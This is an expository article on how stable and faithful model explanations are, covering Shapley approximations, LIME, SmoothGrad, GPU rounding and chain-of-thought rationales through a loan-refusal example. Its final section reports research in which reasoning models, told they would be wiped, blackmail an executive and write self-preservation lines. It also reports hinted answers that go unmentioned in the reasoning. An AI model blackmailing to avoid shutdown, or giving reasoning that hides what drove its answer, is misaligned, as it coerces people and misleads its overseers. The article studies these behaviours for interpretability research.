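The fidelity test for the fitted linear model wouldn't reveal the mistake either. On the eight groups in layer 1, the total squared error is 1.625 for the wrong attributions in the table and 1.667 for the exact Shapley values. The wrong attributions score better because the method fits them to minimise the error on those groups. Adding the six groups with two features present would complete the set and give the exact values.

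On real datasets, the size of the error varied a lot. Kelodjou and colleagues compared first-layer values with exact ones for three types of model, using Kendall's tau for the ranking and $R^2$ for the numbers. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every feature the same attribution. These are the lowest and highest averages among the three models:

| Dataset | Features | Kendall's tau | $R^2$ |
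|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Movies | 19 | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Adult income | 12 | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.41 to 1.00 |
| Dry beans | 16 | 0.75 to 0.86 | −0.07 to 0.75 |
| Credit card default | 23 | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.02 to 0.94 |

They describe the rankings as almost the same, which is fair for house prices and movies but less so for credit card default, the dataset closest to Alice's case. A tau of 0.64 means that about 18% of feature pairs, or roughly 46 of 253, are in the wrong order. A few bad cases pulled down some of the averages, but the median $R^2$ for the worst credit card model was only 0.21. The credit card figures are imprecise because they come from just ten customers. Even so, a lender shouldn't use the first layer alone without checking it against exact values for some of its own applicants.

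### Widening LIME's neighbourhood

LIME has a setting that appears to exchange faithfulness for stability directly. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, studied the kernel width $w$, which determines how quickly a variation loses weight as it gets further from the applicant:

$$\text{weight}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{distance}^2}{w}\right).$$

A point at distance 1 gets a weight of about 0.04 if the kernel width $w$ is 0.3, and about 0.72 if $w$ is 3. With a wide kernel, the straight line therefore describes a larger part of the model, and a straight line usually fits a curve less well over a longer stretch.

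Visani and colleagues tested this on a one-feature curve with several bends. As they widened the kernel, the fitted line's $R^2$ fell and their Coefficients Stability Index rose. They expected the rise because ordinary regression estimates a slope more precisely when the data points are more spread out.

The trade-off may not always be this direct. The textbook result assumes that the points stay equally far from the line as they spread out. That may be roughly true near a sudden jump in the model's output. On a smooth curve, though, a narrower neighbourhood also brings the points closer to the line, so the slope can vary less between runs if enough points fall inside it.

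The other problem, noted earlier, is that the index's score depends on the width of the confidence intervals as well as on how much the slopes vary. A narrow kernel may therefore score low because LIME's intervals were too short, rather than because the slopes varied more than they did with a wide kernel.

Still, if LIME scatters its sample points over the whole dataset, a narrow kernel leaves it with few useful ones. Drawing more points near the applicant fixes this while preserving faithfulness. Widening the kernel takes less computing time, but it changes what the explanation describes. Visani and colleagues themselves warn that as the fit gets worse, explanations become "increasingly more global", averaging over many local bends in the model.

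Their medical example shows what a patient could lose. They trained a model on the records of 14,407 people to predict the risk of death over 20 years, and explained its predictions for two of them. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old, but by only 0.79 for a 49-year-old. A kernel wide enough to include everyone would give both people nearly the same, very stable figure.

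With OptiLIME, built by Visani and colleagues, the user makes this choice explicitly by setting the $R^2$ that the line must reach. The program then searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. With a target of 0.9, the search took about two minutes for each of these two people. The younger person needed a narrower kernel, which made the explanation less stable, probably because the model curves more sharply there. Setting the fit before widening the kernel is consistent with the case for putting faithfulness first. The user has to judge what target to set, and a line that fits well on average can still be badly wrong about one feature.

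Visani and colleagues found another setting that distorts explanations unnecessarily. By default, LIME uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Statisticians use it to prevent noise in the data from producing wild estimates, but LIME's data are the model's outputs, which contain no noise. With a narrow kernel, the weights are so small that the penalty dominates, and the fitted line becomes much flatter than the model's curve. A large enough penalty would make every coefficient practically zero on every run, so the explanation would again be stable but contain no information about the model.

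### Smoothing gradients

The clearest proofs of a trade-off concern robustness, meaning similar explanations for similar inputs. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness. If the model responds smoothly to small changes in the input, robust explanations need not be less faithful. If it doesn't, smoothing the model before explaining it makes the explanations more robust but may make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and report supporting experiments on six explanation methods and four neural-network architectures.

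A one-feature model shows how the loss arises. Let

$$f(x)=\sin(10x),$$

which has a slope of exactly 10 at $x=0$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, SmoothGrad's result at zero with unlimited samples is

$$10\,e^{-50\sigma^2}.$$

For $\sigma=0.05$ this is 8.8, close to the true value of 10. For $\sigma=0.2$ it is only 1.35, because the noise reaches parts of the wave where the curve is falling, and the rises and falls largely cancel out. More samples would bring the estimate closer to 1.35, not to 10.

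The smoothed answer is the exact slope of a different model, $0.135\sin(10x)$, a wave of the same shape but less than a seventh of the height. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes smoothing in general as explaining a substitute for the model, and defines and measures the resulting "explanation gap" for several methods.

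Smoothing also makes the explanation less reproducible. The plain gradient is 10 on every run, whereas SmoothGrad with 100 noisy copies and $\sigma=0.2$ would average 1.35, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 between runs. This method would not help a lender worried about Alice getting two different lists for one application.

Smoothing doesn't always make explanations more robust. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) gives the example of a cubic function, for which wider smoothing made SmoothGrad less faithful and no more robust. For $f(x)=x^3$, the true slope is $3x^2$ and the smoothed slope is $3x^2+3\sigma^2$. Smoothing adds the same amount everywhere, so the difference between the explanations for two nearby inputs doesn't change. With $\sigma=1$, the smoothed slope at $x=1$ is 6, while the true slope is 3.

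Whether smoothing loses faithfulness at all depends on what the explanation is for. Stadler and colleagues note that the gradient is the most accurate description at a single point but may be a poor guide to the neighbourhood around it. The sine wave illustrates this if someone uses each slope to predict what happens when $x$ increases from zero:

| Increase in $x$ | Actual change in output | Prediction from the true slope (10) | Prediction from the smoothed slope (1.35) |
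|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 2.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | −0.96 | 5.00 | 0.68 |

The true slope is far more accurate for the smallest change, but the smoothed slope is more accurate for the two larger ones. This helps explain why some researchers find that moderate smoothing makes explanations more faithful while others prove that it makes them less so. Alice is unlikely to change her savings by one euro, so the larger changes matter more to her. But directly calculating the effect of a realistic change would serve her better than either slope.

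Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied how smoothing affects explanations when a developer retrains the model. They split a million photographs in half, trained an image classifier on each half, and compared the 500 pixels that each classifier's gradient marked as most important in the same picture. Smoothing doubled the average overlap, from 0.061 for plain gradients to 0.122 for SmoothGrad, but most of the marked pixels still differed. The smoothed maps also moved further from the plain gradients as the noise increased.

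Ye and Farnia call that distance a loss of fidelity. This makes sense if the plain gradient is the right account of the model, but the sine wave shows that the gradient isn't always the most useful account. They suggest that someone debugging a wrong classification should prefer fidelity, while someone using a model to discover what matters in the world should prefer stability. For example, a scientist looking for signs of anaemia in photographs of the eye wants a pattern that would still appear if the model were retrained.

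### Averaging over retrained models

For retrained models, there is a proof that nobody can have everything. *The Attribution Impossibility* considers rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, and defines three things one might want from a ranking:

- **Faithful.** It puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model relies more on $j$.
- **Stable.** It is the same ranking for every model that the developer might have trained.
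- **Complete.** It puts every pair of features in some order, with no ties.

The proof needs one assumption, the *Rashomon property*, which is that for two strongly related features, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio, training could produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking has to place one feature above the other, say income above the debt ratio. A stable ranking then keeps that order for both models. But the second model relies more on the debt ratio, so the ranking is not faithful to it. Therefore, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. The computer proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

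The argument is sound but narrower than the title suggests. "Stable" here means that the ranking is the same whichever model it describes, so it can't match models that differ. Stability and faithfulness don't conflict for a single trained model. A lender can compute exact Shapley values for the model it uses, and the result will be faithful to those values, complete, and the same on every run.

The paper also shows that the assumption must hold when the two features are interchangeable in the data, the type of model can swap them, and training involves chance but favours neither. Two retrained models then disagree about the features' order half the time. Real features are rarely perfect substitutes. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.7, a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects stopped the reversals. At a correlation of 0.9, one of the paper's tables shows no reversals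 for that difference, but another shows 48%.

The problem seems common. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at its chosen threshold of 10%, so the true share is probably higher. But these rankings average importance over many people, so the figure doesn't measure how often Alice's own top three reasons would change.

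The proposed remedy, DASH, trains about 25 models with different seeds, averages the size of each feature's SHAP values across them, and reports a tie when two averages are too close to separate. In a simulation, pairs of single models disagreed about the order of two correlated features 16–19% of the time. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3–4%. Resampling the SHAP calculation for a single model made no difference, because the disagreement came from differences between the models.

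The paper's summary promises a rate below 1% with 25 models, which its own results don't always support. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models and reached zero only with 50. The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. If $\Delta$ is the average gap between their attributions and $s$ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, then keeping reversals to 5% takes about

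$$2.71\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. For that pair the gap was about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives about 120. A developer can save some of this work by starting with five models and training more only if some pairs remain unclear.

More importantly, an average over 25 models doesn't generally explain the one that refused Alice. Suppose the lender's model gives her income an attribution of 0.30 and her debt ratio zero. Of the 25 models, 13 give these attributions and 12 give the reverse. The average is then 0.156 for income and 0.144 for debt ratio, so DASH would probably report a tie. If the lender then tells Alice that the two factors counted about equally, she may pay off debts even though the lender's model doesn't use her debt ratio.

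*The Attribution Impossibility* partly acknowledges this. It says that faithfulness concerns a particular model and stability concerns the population of models, and it advises anyone debugging a deployed model to report that model's own SHAP values with a warning that they may be unstable. Yet it recommends a tie for a lender's refusal letter and calls the result honest. It counts a tie as having no unfaithfulness because a tie ranks neither feature first. But a reader will take "jointly the primary risk factors" as a claim about the decision, and in this example the claim is false. A tie isn't faithful by the paper's own first definition either, because it doesn't rank the more important feature first.

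The average could still help Alice with her next application. If the lender retrains its model every year, that application will go to a different model, and the average shows which features such models tend to use. The lender should present this as advice about the future, separately from the reasons for the refusal.

The average would explain the decision if the lender made it by averaging the predictions of all 25 models. Shapley values are linear, so averaging the 25 models' Shapley values for Alice, keeping their signs and using the same background data, gives exactly the combined model's Shapley values. Her explanation would be faithful, and retraining the whole set would change it less than retraining a single model would change that model's explanation. The lender would have to run 25 models instead of one and check that the combined model predicts well enough. As in Tan and Tian's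 result for robustness, the explanation becomes more stable without becoming less faithful because the model itself is more stable.

### Which kinds of stability are free

An attribution can be made stable across repeated runs on the same model and input without becoming less faithful, though this takes more computing time. With 16 features, as in Alice's case, the lender can probably compute the exact answer. The trade-off arises when an exact calculation would take too long, or when a lender saves time with a shortcut, such as the first layer, even though it had time for the exact calculation.

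An explanation can be stable across similar applicants or retrained models without losing faithfulness only to the extent that the model treats similar applicants alike, or that the retrained models rely on the same features. Beyond that, a more stable explanation has to leave out real differences. The lender can get that stability by changing the model or by accepting a less faithful account of the current one.

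## What GPU arithmetic does to explanations, and what it costs to control

Fixing the seed or calculating the exact answer makes an explanation reproducible only if the computer does the arithmetic the same way each time. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large neural networks, often don't. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but a single one can change every word of a language model's rationale from some point on.

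### Why the order of addition matters

A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Neither result is the exact answer, 1,008. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, though the true sum is zero.

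Language models commonly run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, it can store only multiples of 0.125, so it rounds 20.06 to 20.0 and 20.07 to 20.125. The spacing between values in the 32-bit format FP32 is 65,536 times smaller.

A language model chooses each token by scoring every candidate. Suppose a model is explaining why Alice was refused, and the candidate "credit" scores 20.0. "Savings" scores 20.06 if the GPU adds the parts of its score in one order and 20.07 if it adds them in another. Rounding turns 20.06 into 20.0, which ties with "credit", and 20.07 into 20.125, which puts "savings" ahead. The software breaks the tie by taking whichever token comes first in the model's vocabulary, say "credit". Each later token depends on the text so far, so one explanation continues with Alice's credit history and the other with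 her savings. This can happen even under greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model's most likely word changed between two runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so the two words' scores were almost equal in the second run but differed by 0.125 in the first. That difference is the spacing between adjacent BF16 values in the range from 16 to 32.

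### How other people's requests change the order

People often attribute these differences to a GPU's many cores, which work at once and finish in an unpredictable order. He and colleagues show that this is mostly wrong for language models producing text. When they multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got identical results every time.

The order of addition depends instead on the *batch*, the group of requests a server processes together. When there are many requests, the software can give each core whole sums. With few requests, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The number of people using the server at that moment can therefore change the numbers the model computes for Alice.

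Software has *batch invariance* if the result for one request doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. To achieve it, He and colleagues rewrote the *kernels*, or small GPU programs, for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers. One of these is attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. If there are 1,000 earlier tokens, the new kernel always cuts them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Ordinary software might use four pieces of 250 or some other division, depending on how many cores it needs to keep busy.

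In a test of the effect, Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese language model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

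The batch-invariant software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the ordinary software. Thinking Machines had not put much work into optimising the kernels, so these figures probably overstate the necessary slowdown.

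### Precision, probabilities and seeds

A batch-invariant server can still give a different answer on another type of GPU. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models with greedy decoding on every combination of two GPU types, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The worst case was a small reasoning model from the DeepSeek family on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In BF16, the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was about nine percentage points for accuracy, or nearly three problems, and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. In FP32, both were zero. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the same model's answers differed between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

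Models that answered without long reasoning were more consistent, probably because rounding has more chances to change a token in a longer text. The same effect would make long rationales harder to reproduce.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times in batches with other requests and recorded how much the probabilities of the ten leading candidates for each token changed. About 90% of these probabilities changed by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% changed by as much as 5%. Most of the candidates had almost no chance of being selected. Probabilities between about 10% and 90% changed much more, and by similar amounts across all four models and four types of GPU.

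The reason is how the model converts scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a shift of 0.125 in the gap between their scores moves a probability of 50% to 53.1%, but moves 99% only to 99.1%. A lender could therefore look for fragile points in a rationale after a single run by checking where two tokens had similar probabilities. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating the effect of rounding this way instead of repeating the whole run many times.

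Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches when they changed the number of GPUs at each batch size, while Fu and colleagues found more with large batches when they changed the other prompts on a single GPU. Because the two studies changed different things, their results don't necessarily conflict. Neither suggests that a lender could make its rationales repeatable just by choosing the right batch size.

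Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem either. When a model samples a token, the software in effect divides a line from 0 to 1 among the candidates, gives each a stretch equal to its probability, and picks the one where a random number falls. Suppose "savings" takes up the line from 0 to 0.50 and "credit" the rest, so the random number 0.52 selects "credit". If rounding raises the probability of "savings" to 0.53, the same random number selects "savings". Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, note that a seed usually can't remove this variation when another company runs the server. A lender that buys access to a language model may have no control over the batches.

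### Getting different GPUs to agree

Using FP32 throughout makes changes rare, but it roughly doubles both memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' alternative, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to FP32 just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups, and the model needed 34% less memory than with FP32 throughout.

Greater precision does not guarantee identical text, because the order of addition still varies. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that with FP32, changing the batch never changed the chosen token in 32,640 steps. This is the paper's best result for precision, but it is still compatible with a true rate of about one change in 11,000 steps.

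Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often such changes should happen. In about 1% of steps, the scores of the top two tokens were within 0.1 of each other, so a 300-token rationale would contain about three near-ties. In BF16, switching to another type of GPU typically shifted the gap between the two scores by 0.06. Near a tie, reducing rounding error tenfold reduced the number of changed tokens only tenfold, and no level of precision eliminated the changes.

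Their own program, ReproFuse, instead adds numbers in the same order on every GPU for a given size of calculation. It also avoids *tensor cores*, the fast multiplication units in Nvidia's GPUs, because they round in undocumented ways that differ between generations. An earlier library, described in *Verde* (2025), also controlled the order of operations across different hardware.

Cooper and colleagues compared the methods on three generations of GPU, using three models and four sets of problems. With ordinary BF16 software, between 31% and 100% of the problems in a set produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. With LayerCast, the figure was at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, it was zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set. A single problem differed in the other combination, which they traced to the attention kernel, a component ReproFuse doesn't control.

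| Remedy | What it makes repeatable | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Text on one type of GPU, whatever the server load | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| FP32 throughout | Nearly all text, across GPU types | About twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | Nearly all text, across GPU types | 34% less memory than FP32 throughout |
| ReproFuse | Most of the model's arithmetic exactly, on three GPU generations | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

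### Rounding in feature attributions

Rounding should matter much less for sampling-based attributions, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, than for a rationale. These methods run the model on many altered applications, and a small error in one output doesn't affect the next. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that a model's predictions can stay stable despite rounding differences.

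Alice's attribution for savings ranged from 0.028 to 0.065 when the random sample changed. FP32 can store a probability such as 0.94 to about seven decimal places, so rounding would contribute very little to this variation. Rounding could matter if the lender used BF16, whose values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. Two features whose attributions differed by less than that might swap places in the ranking.

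Gradient methods have an additional difficulty because they run the network's calculations backwards from the output to find how it depends on each input. In this *backward pass*, several cores may add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so a gradient can change between runs on the same machine with the same batch. The same explanation is usually given for varying text, but it is mostly wrong for the forward pass.

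PyTorch is widely used software for building neural networks. According to its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026), three of PyTorch's four attention kernels are repeatable in the forward pass but not, by default, in the backward pass. A setting that requires deterministic algorithms makes two of the three repeatable and disables the third. But if the developer chooses to receive warnings instead of errors, PyTorch continues to use the unrepeatable versions.

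Some other operations have no repeatable version. PyTorch's documentation for *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists several that stop with an error in the backward pass on a GPU, including common ways of resizing an image and of averaging over its regions. A developer who needs a repeatable gradient through one of these has to write the operation differently.

A software upgrade can also change which results are repeatable. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or between CPUs (ordinary processors) and GPUs, even with identical seeds. In the forum thread *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a reply explains that PyTorch guarantees repeatability for the embedding gradient only when the developer has turned on the deterministic setting. That gradient matters mainly for training, but a lender could have the same problem with an operation its explanations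 use.

The resulting differences may usually be too small to notice. In the 2019 security study described earlier, gradient methods chose exactly the same top features on every run. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, repeated gradient calculations for Google's language model Gemma-4 and measured the *cosine similarity* between runs, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In BF16 it was at least 0.9989.

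There is little direct evidence of how changing the hardware affects attributions. In early experiments for *Strengthening Interpretability*, Singhi and Kumari (2024) noticed by eye that maps from Guided Integrated Gradients looked "starkly different" on a GPU and a CPU. This method uses gradients to choose each step of its path from the reference image to the actual one, so a small rounding difference early on might change the rest of the path. To follow up on the observation, they compared explanations of an image before and after JPEG compression. The Guided Integrated Gradients maps changed more than those of the two other basic methods, but this test changes the input, so it measures robustness and can't be used to tell how much of the original difference came from the hardware.

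### Explaining a decision under different arithmetic

Fixing the order of addition makes arithmetic repeatable. This slows the computation but doesn't make the explanation less faithful, because every order approximates the same sum and none is more the model's real calculation than any other. When Cooper and colleagues replaced LayerCast's varying order with a fixed one, one model's scores on two sets of problems stayed the same, and another's changed by one or two problems per set. The error compared with 64-bit arithmetic stayed at about one part in ten million.

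The exception is when the lender makes a decision with one kind of arithmetic and explains it with another. Suppose it scores applications in BF16 for speed but recomputes explanations in FP32 to make them reproducible. The recomputed explanations may all match, but they describe a calculation that the lender didn't use to make the decision.

The two calculations will often be close enough for this not to matter, but Lee found a case where they weren't. On long prompts, BF16 and FP32 gradients for Gemma-4 agreed well in the upper third of the network, but in the lower third their similarity was close to zero. The difference came from the forward pass, where the internal values in the two formats typically differed by about 1%. When Lee ran the backward pass in FP32 on values saved from the BF16 forward pass, it reproduced the BF16 gradient almost exactly.

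Those gradients were sensitive to even much smaller changes. When Lee added random noise of about one part in 10,000 to the FP32 values, only three of ten gradients kept a similarity above 0.9 with the original. A gradient that sensitive is a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed the input, whichever format produced it.

On one medical scan, more than half of the squared gradient at one layer fell on a single dark patch near the edge of the image, not on the lesion the model was supposed to find. Yet removing the image-token outputs of the part of the network that carried this gradient hardly affected the model's performance. Using FP32 would make a gradient explanation of that scan repeatable, but the explanation would still be uninformative.

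These were gradients for training the model, not published explanations. The problem was less severe in other cases. On short prompts, the similarity in the lowest layers was typically around 0.7, and on the scans it was between 0.67 and 0.93 for another model, Qwen3.8-27B. But Lee found the same breakdown in gradients with respect to the network's internal values, which an attribution to the input would have to pass through.

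A larger mismatch arises when a company runs a compressed copy of a model, on a phone for example, but explains the original. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, compressed five image classifiers by storing their weights in eight bits or four. They then explained the original and compressed versions with LIME and with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that highlights regions of an image. Accuracy was a poor guide to whether the explanations survived:

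| Classifier, eight-bit copy against original | Correlation of LIME maps | Correlation of Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| ResNet18 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.670 |

LIME's random draws could account for some of the difference, though DenseNet161's score suggests that they don't always matter much. Compression also changes the weights, so it alters the model more than switching from BF16 to FP32 does. For EfficientNet-B0, an explanation of the original model could be stable and faithful to that model but give the phone's user little information about the compressed copy that made the decision.

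A lender can avoid the mismatch by using repeatable arithmetic for both the decision and the explanation, or by computing the explanation when it makes the decision and storing it. An auditor who recomputes the explanation later should first recompute the decision and check that its scores match the recorded ones digit for digit. If they don't, the new explanation may describe a different calculation.

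To pass that check, the lender has to record the type of GPU and the exact number format, in addition to what any rerun requires. Recording "FP32" is not enough, because Nvidia's GPUs often carry out FP32 multiplications in a format that keeps far fewer digits. The lender also has to record the exact prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard template inserted the current date, so tests run over two days produced different text for up to 37.6% of problems that should have matched. An auditor rerunning Alice's rationale a year later could mistake the effect of the new date for a hardware fault.

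She may also no longer have access to the same GPU. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how to reproduce the arithmetic of Nvidia's tensor cores on an ordinary processor. According to Cooper and colleagues, this is about ten times slower. An auditor could accept that for one disputed letter, but a lender probably couldn't for every application.

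## Whether a fixed rationale from a language model explains its decision

A lender that controls the random seed and the arithmetic can reproduce a language model's rationale word for word, but doing so doesn't check the rationale against whatever led the model to refuse Alice. Whether a rationale can explain the refusal depends partly on when the model wrote it.

### Before the answer or after it

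If a model writes out its reasoning first, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*, it computes its answer partly from that text, so the reasoning can influence the decision. An explanation that the lender requests after the refusal can't have influenced the decision, because the model writes it from the application and the refusal.

Reasoning written before an answer may still have had no influence on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one direct. The model can still read Alice's application when it writes its answer, so it may take the direct route. The reasoning is then a post-hoc justification, even though it was written first. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts chains of thought off at successive points and measures the model's confidence in its answer at each one.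 Past a certain point, the remaining steps have little effect on the answer, so a lender that quoted the end of a chain might not be quoting the reasoning that led to the decision.

Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that most conversational models chose more like a rational economic agent when they had to explain a risky choice in one sentence, though Claude 4.5 Haiku chose less like one. So if a lender has a model decide on an application without giving reasons, and later runs the application again asking for reasons, the model may explain a different decision.

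### What greedy decoding fixes

Greedy decoding produces one of the many rationales a model could give, and that rationale may not be typical. Suppose a model is stating the main reason for refusing a loan. The next word has a 40% chance of being "credit", a 35% chance of being "savings" and a 25% chance of being "insufficient", which is always followed by "savings". With greedy decoding, the stated reason is always credit. If the lender sampled words with these probabilities instead, 60% of the rationales would give savings as the reason.

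A language model's rationale can vary between runs even when the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), because of rounding on the server. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that runs the same reasoning tasks repeatedly, found that random token sampling was not the main source of variation between runs.

Most of this variation may be in the wording. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked models at temperature 0 to match clients with financial advisors and rank the three client features that most influenced the choice. When the models could name the features in their own words, 93% of the ranked positions changed when the query was repeated. When they had to pick from a fixed list, 24% changed. A lender could get much more consistent reasons by supplying such a list, but this wouldn't make the reasons more accurate.

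### Testing a stated reason by resampling

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to show what caused a decision, because a reasoning model can reach the same decision through many different chains of thought. Their method keeps a chain up to a chosen sentence, has the model regenerate the rest many times, and counts how often each outcome occurs.

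They first applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, ranging from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown.

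Let $q_i$ be the share of continuations that end in outcome $i$ when the sentence is present, and $p_i$ the share when the model has written something with a different meaning instead. The effect of the sentence is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the outcomes, and it grows as the difference grows. If there were only two outcomes, an increase in the rate of blackmail from 50% to 80% would give a value of about 0.19.

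Removing one sentence is often not enough, because the model may make the same point again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the chain. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to eliminate, taking about one to four attempts. Without them, the model's decisions diverged by only about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail otherwise happened half the time, that would change its rate by two to four percentage points. Eliminating sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat to expose the affair, had larger effects.

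Macar and colleagues found no evidence that statements about self-preservation in these chains had an outsized effect on the decision to blackmail, although a reader would naturally take self-preservation to be the model's motive. They describe this as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation played no part. Their test removes the statement from the chain but leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, so the threat of being wiped could still affect the decision without the model writing about it. Similarly, if deleting "her savings are too low" from the reasoning doesn't change the decision to refuse Alice, the sentence may have been unnecessary, but the model could still have used the savings figure in her application.

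They also compared resampling with the more common test of inserting a sentence into a fixed chain. Handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. A researcher who only edits one stored rationale may therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning doesn't matter.

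### Influences that the rationale leaves out

In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues studied hints that changed a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each multiple-choice question 100 times with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong, and 100 times without it. They then chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer but never mentioned the professor.

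They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of the chain, and had it finish the chain 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, then three, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the chain. The increase was usually gradual instead of a jump at one sentence, so the hint's influence was spread through the written reasoning. Across all the chains, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

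Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The chain of thought does help to produce the answer, but a factor that doesn't appear in it has biased what the model writes. There may be no single false sentence for an auditor to find.

The third experiment is the closest to Alice's case. The language model Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. The researchers changed only the name on the résumé, using four names that suggested a Black or White woman or man. They selected eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, with an average of 46% in favour of an interview, and generated 500 chains for each résumé and name, or 16,000 in all. They resampled once from every sentence and grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé. They measured a cluster's effect as the average change in the probability of an interview after the model wrote a sentence of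 that kind.

Describing the candidate as overqualified made rejection much more likely. Mentioning something unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual, often did too. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already determined it.

The name affected how often the model made each kind of remark. For the two groups whose interview rates differed most, Black women and White men, remarks that favoured an interview tended to be more common for the group with the higher interview rate, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate analysis, differences in which remarks appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, but the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. That analysis did not use resampling, so it can't fully separate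 remarks that caused a decision from remarks that merely accompanied it.

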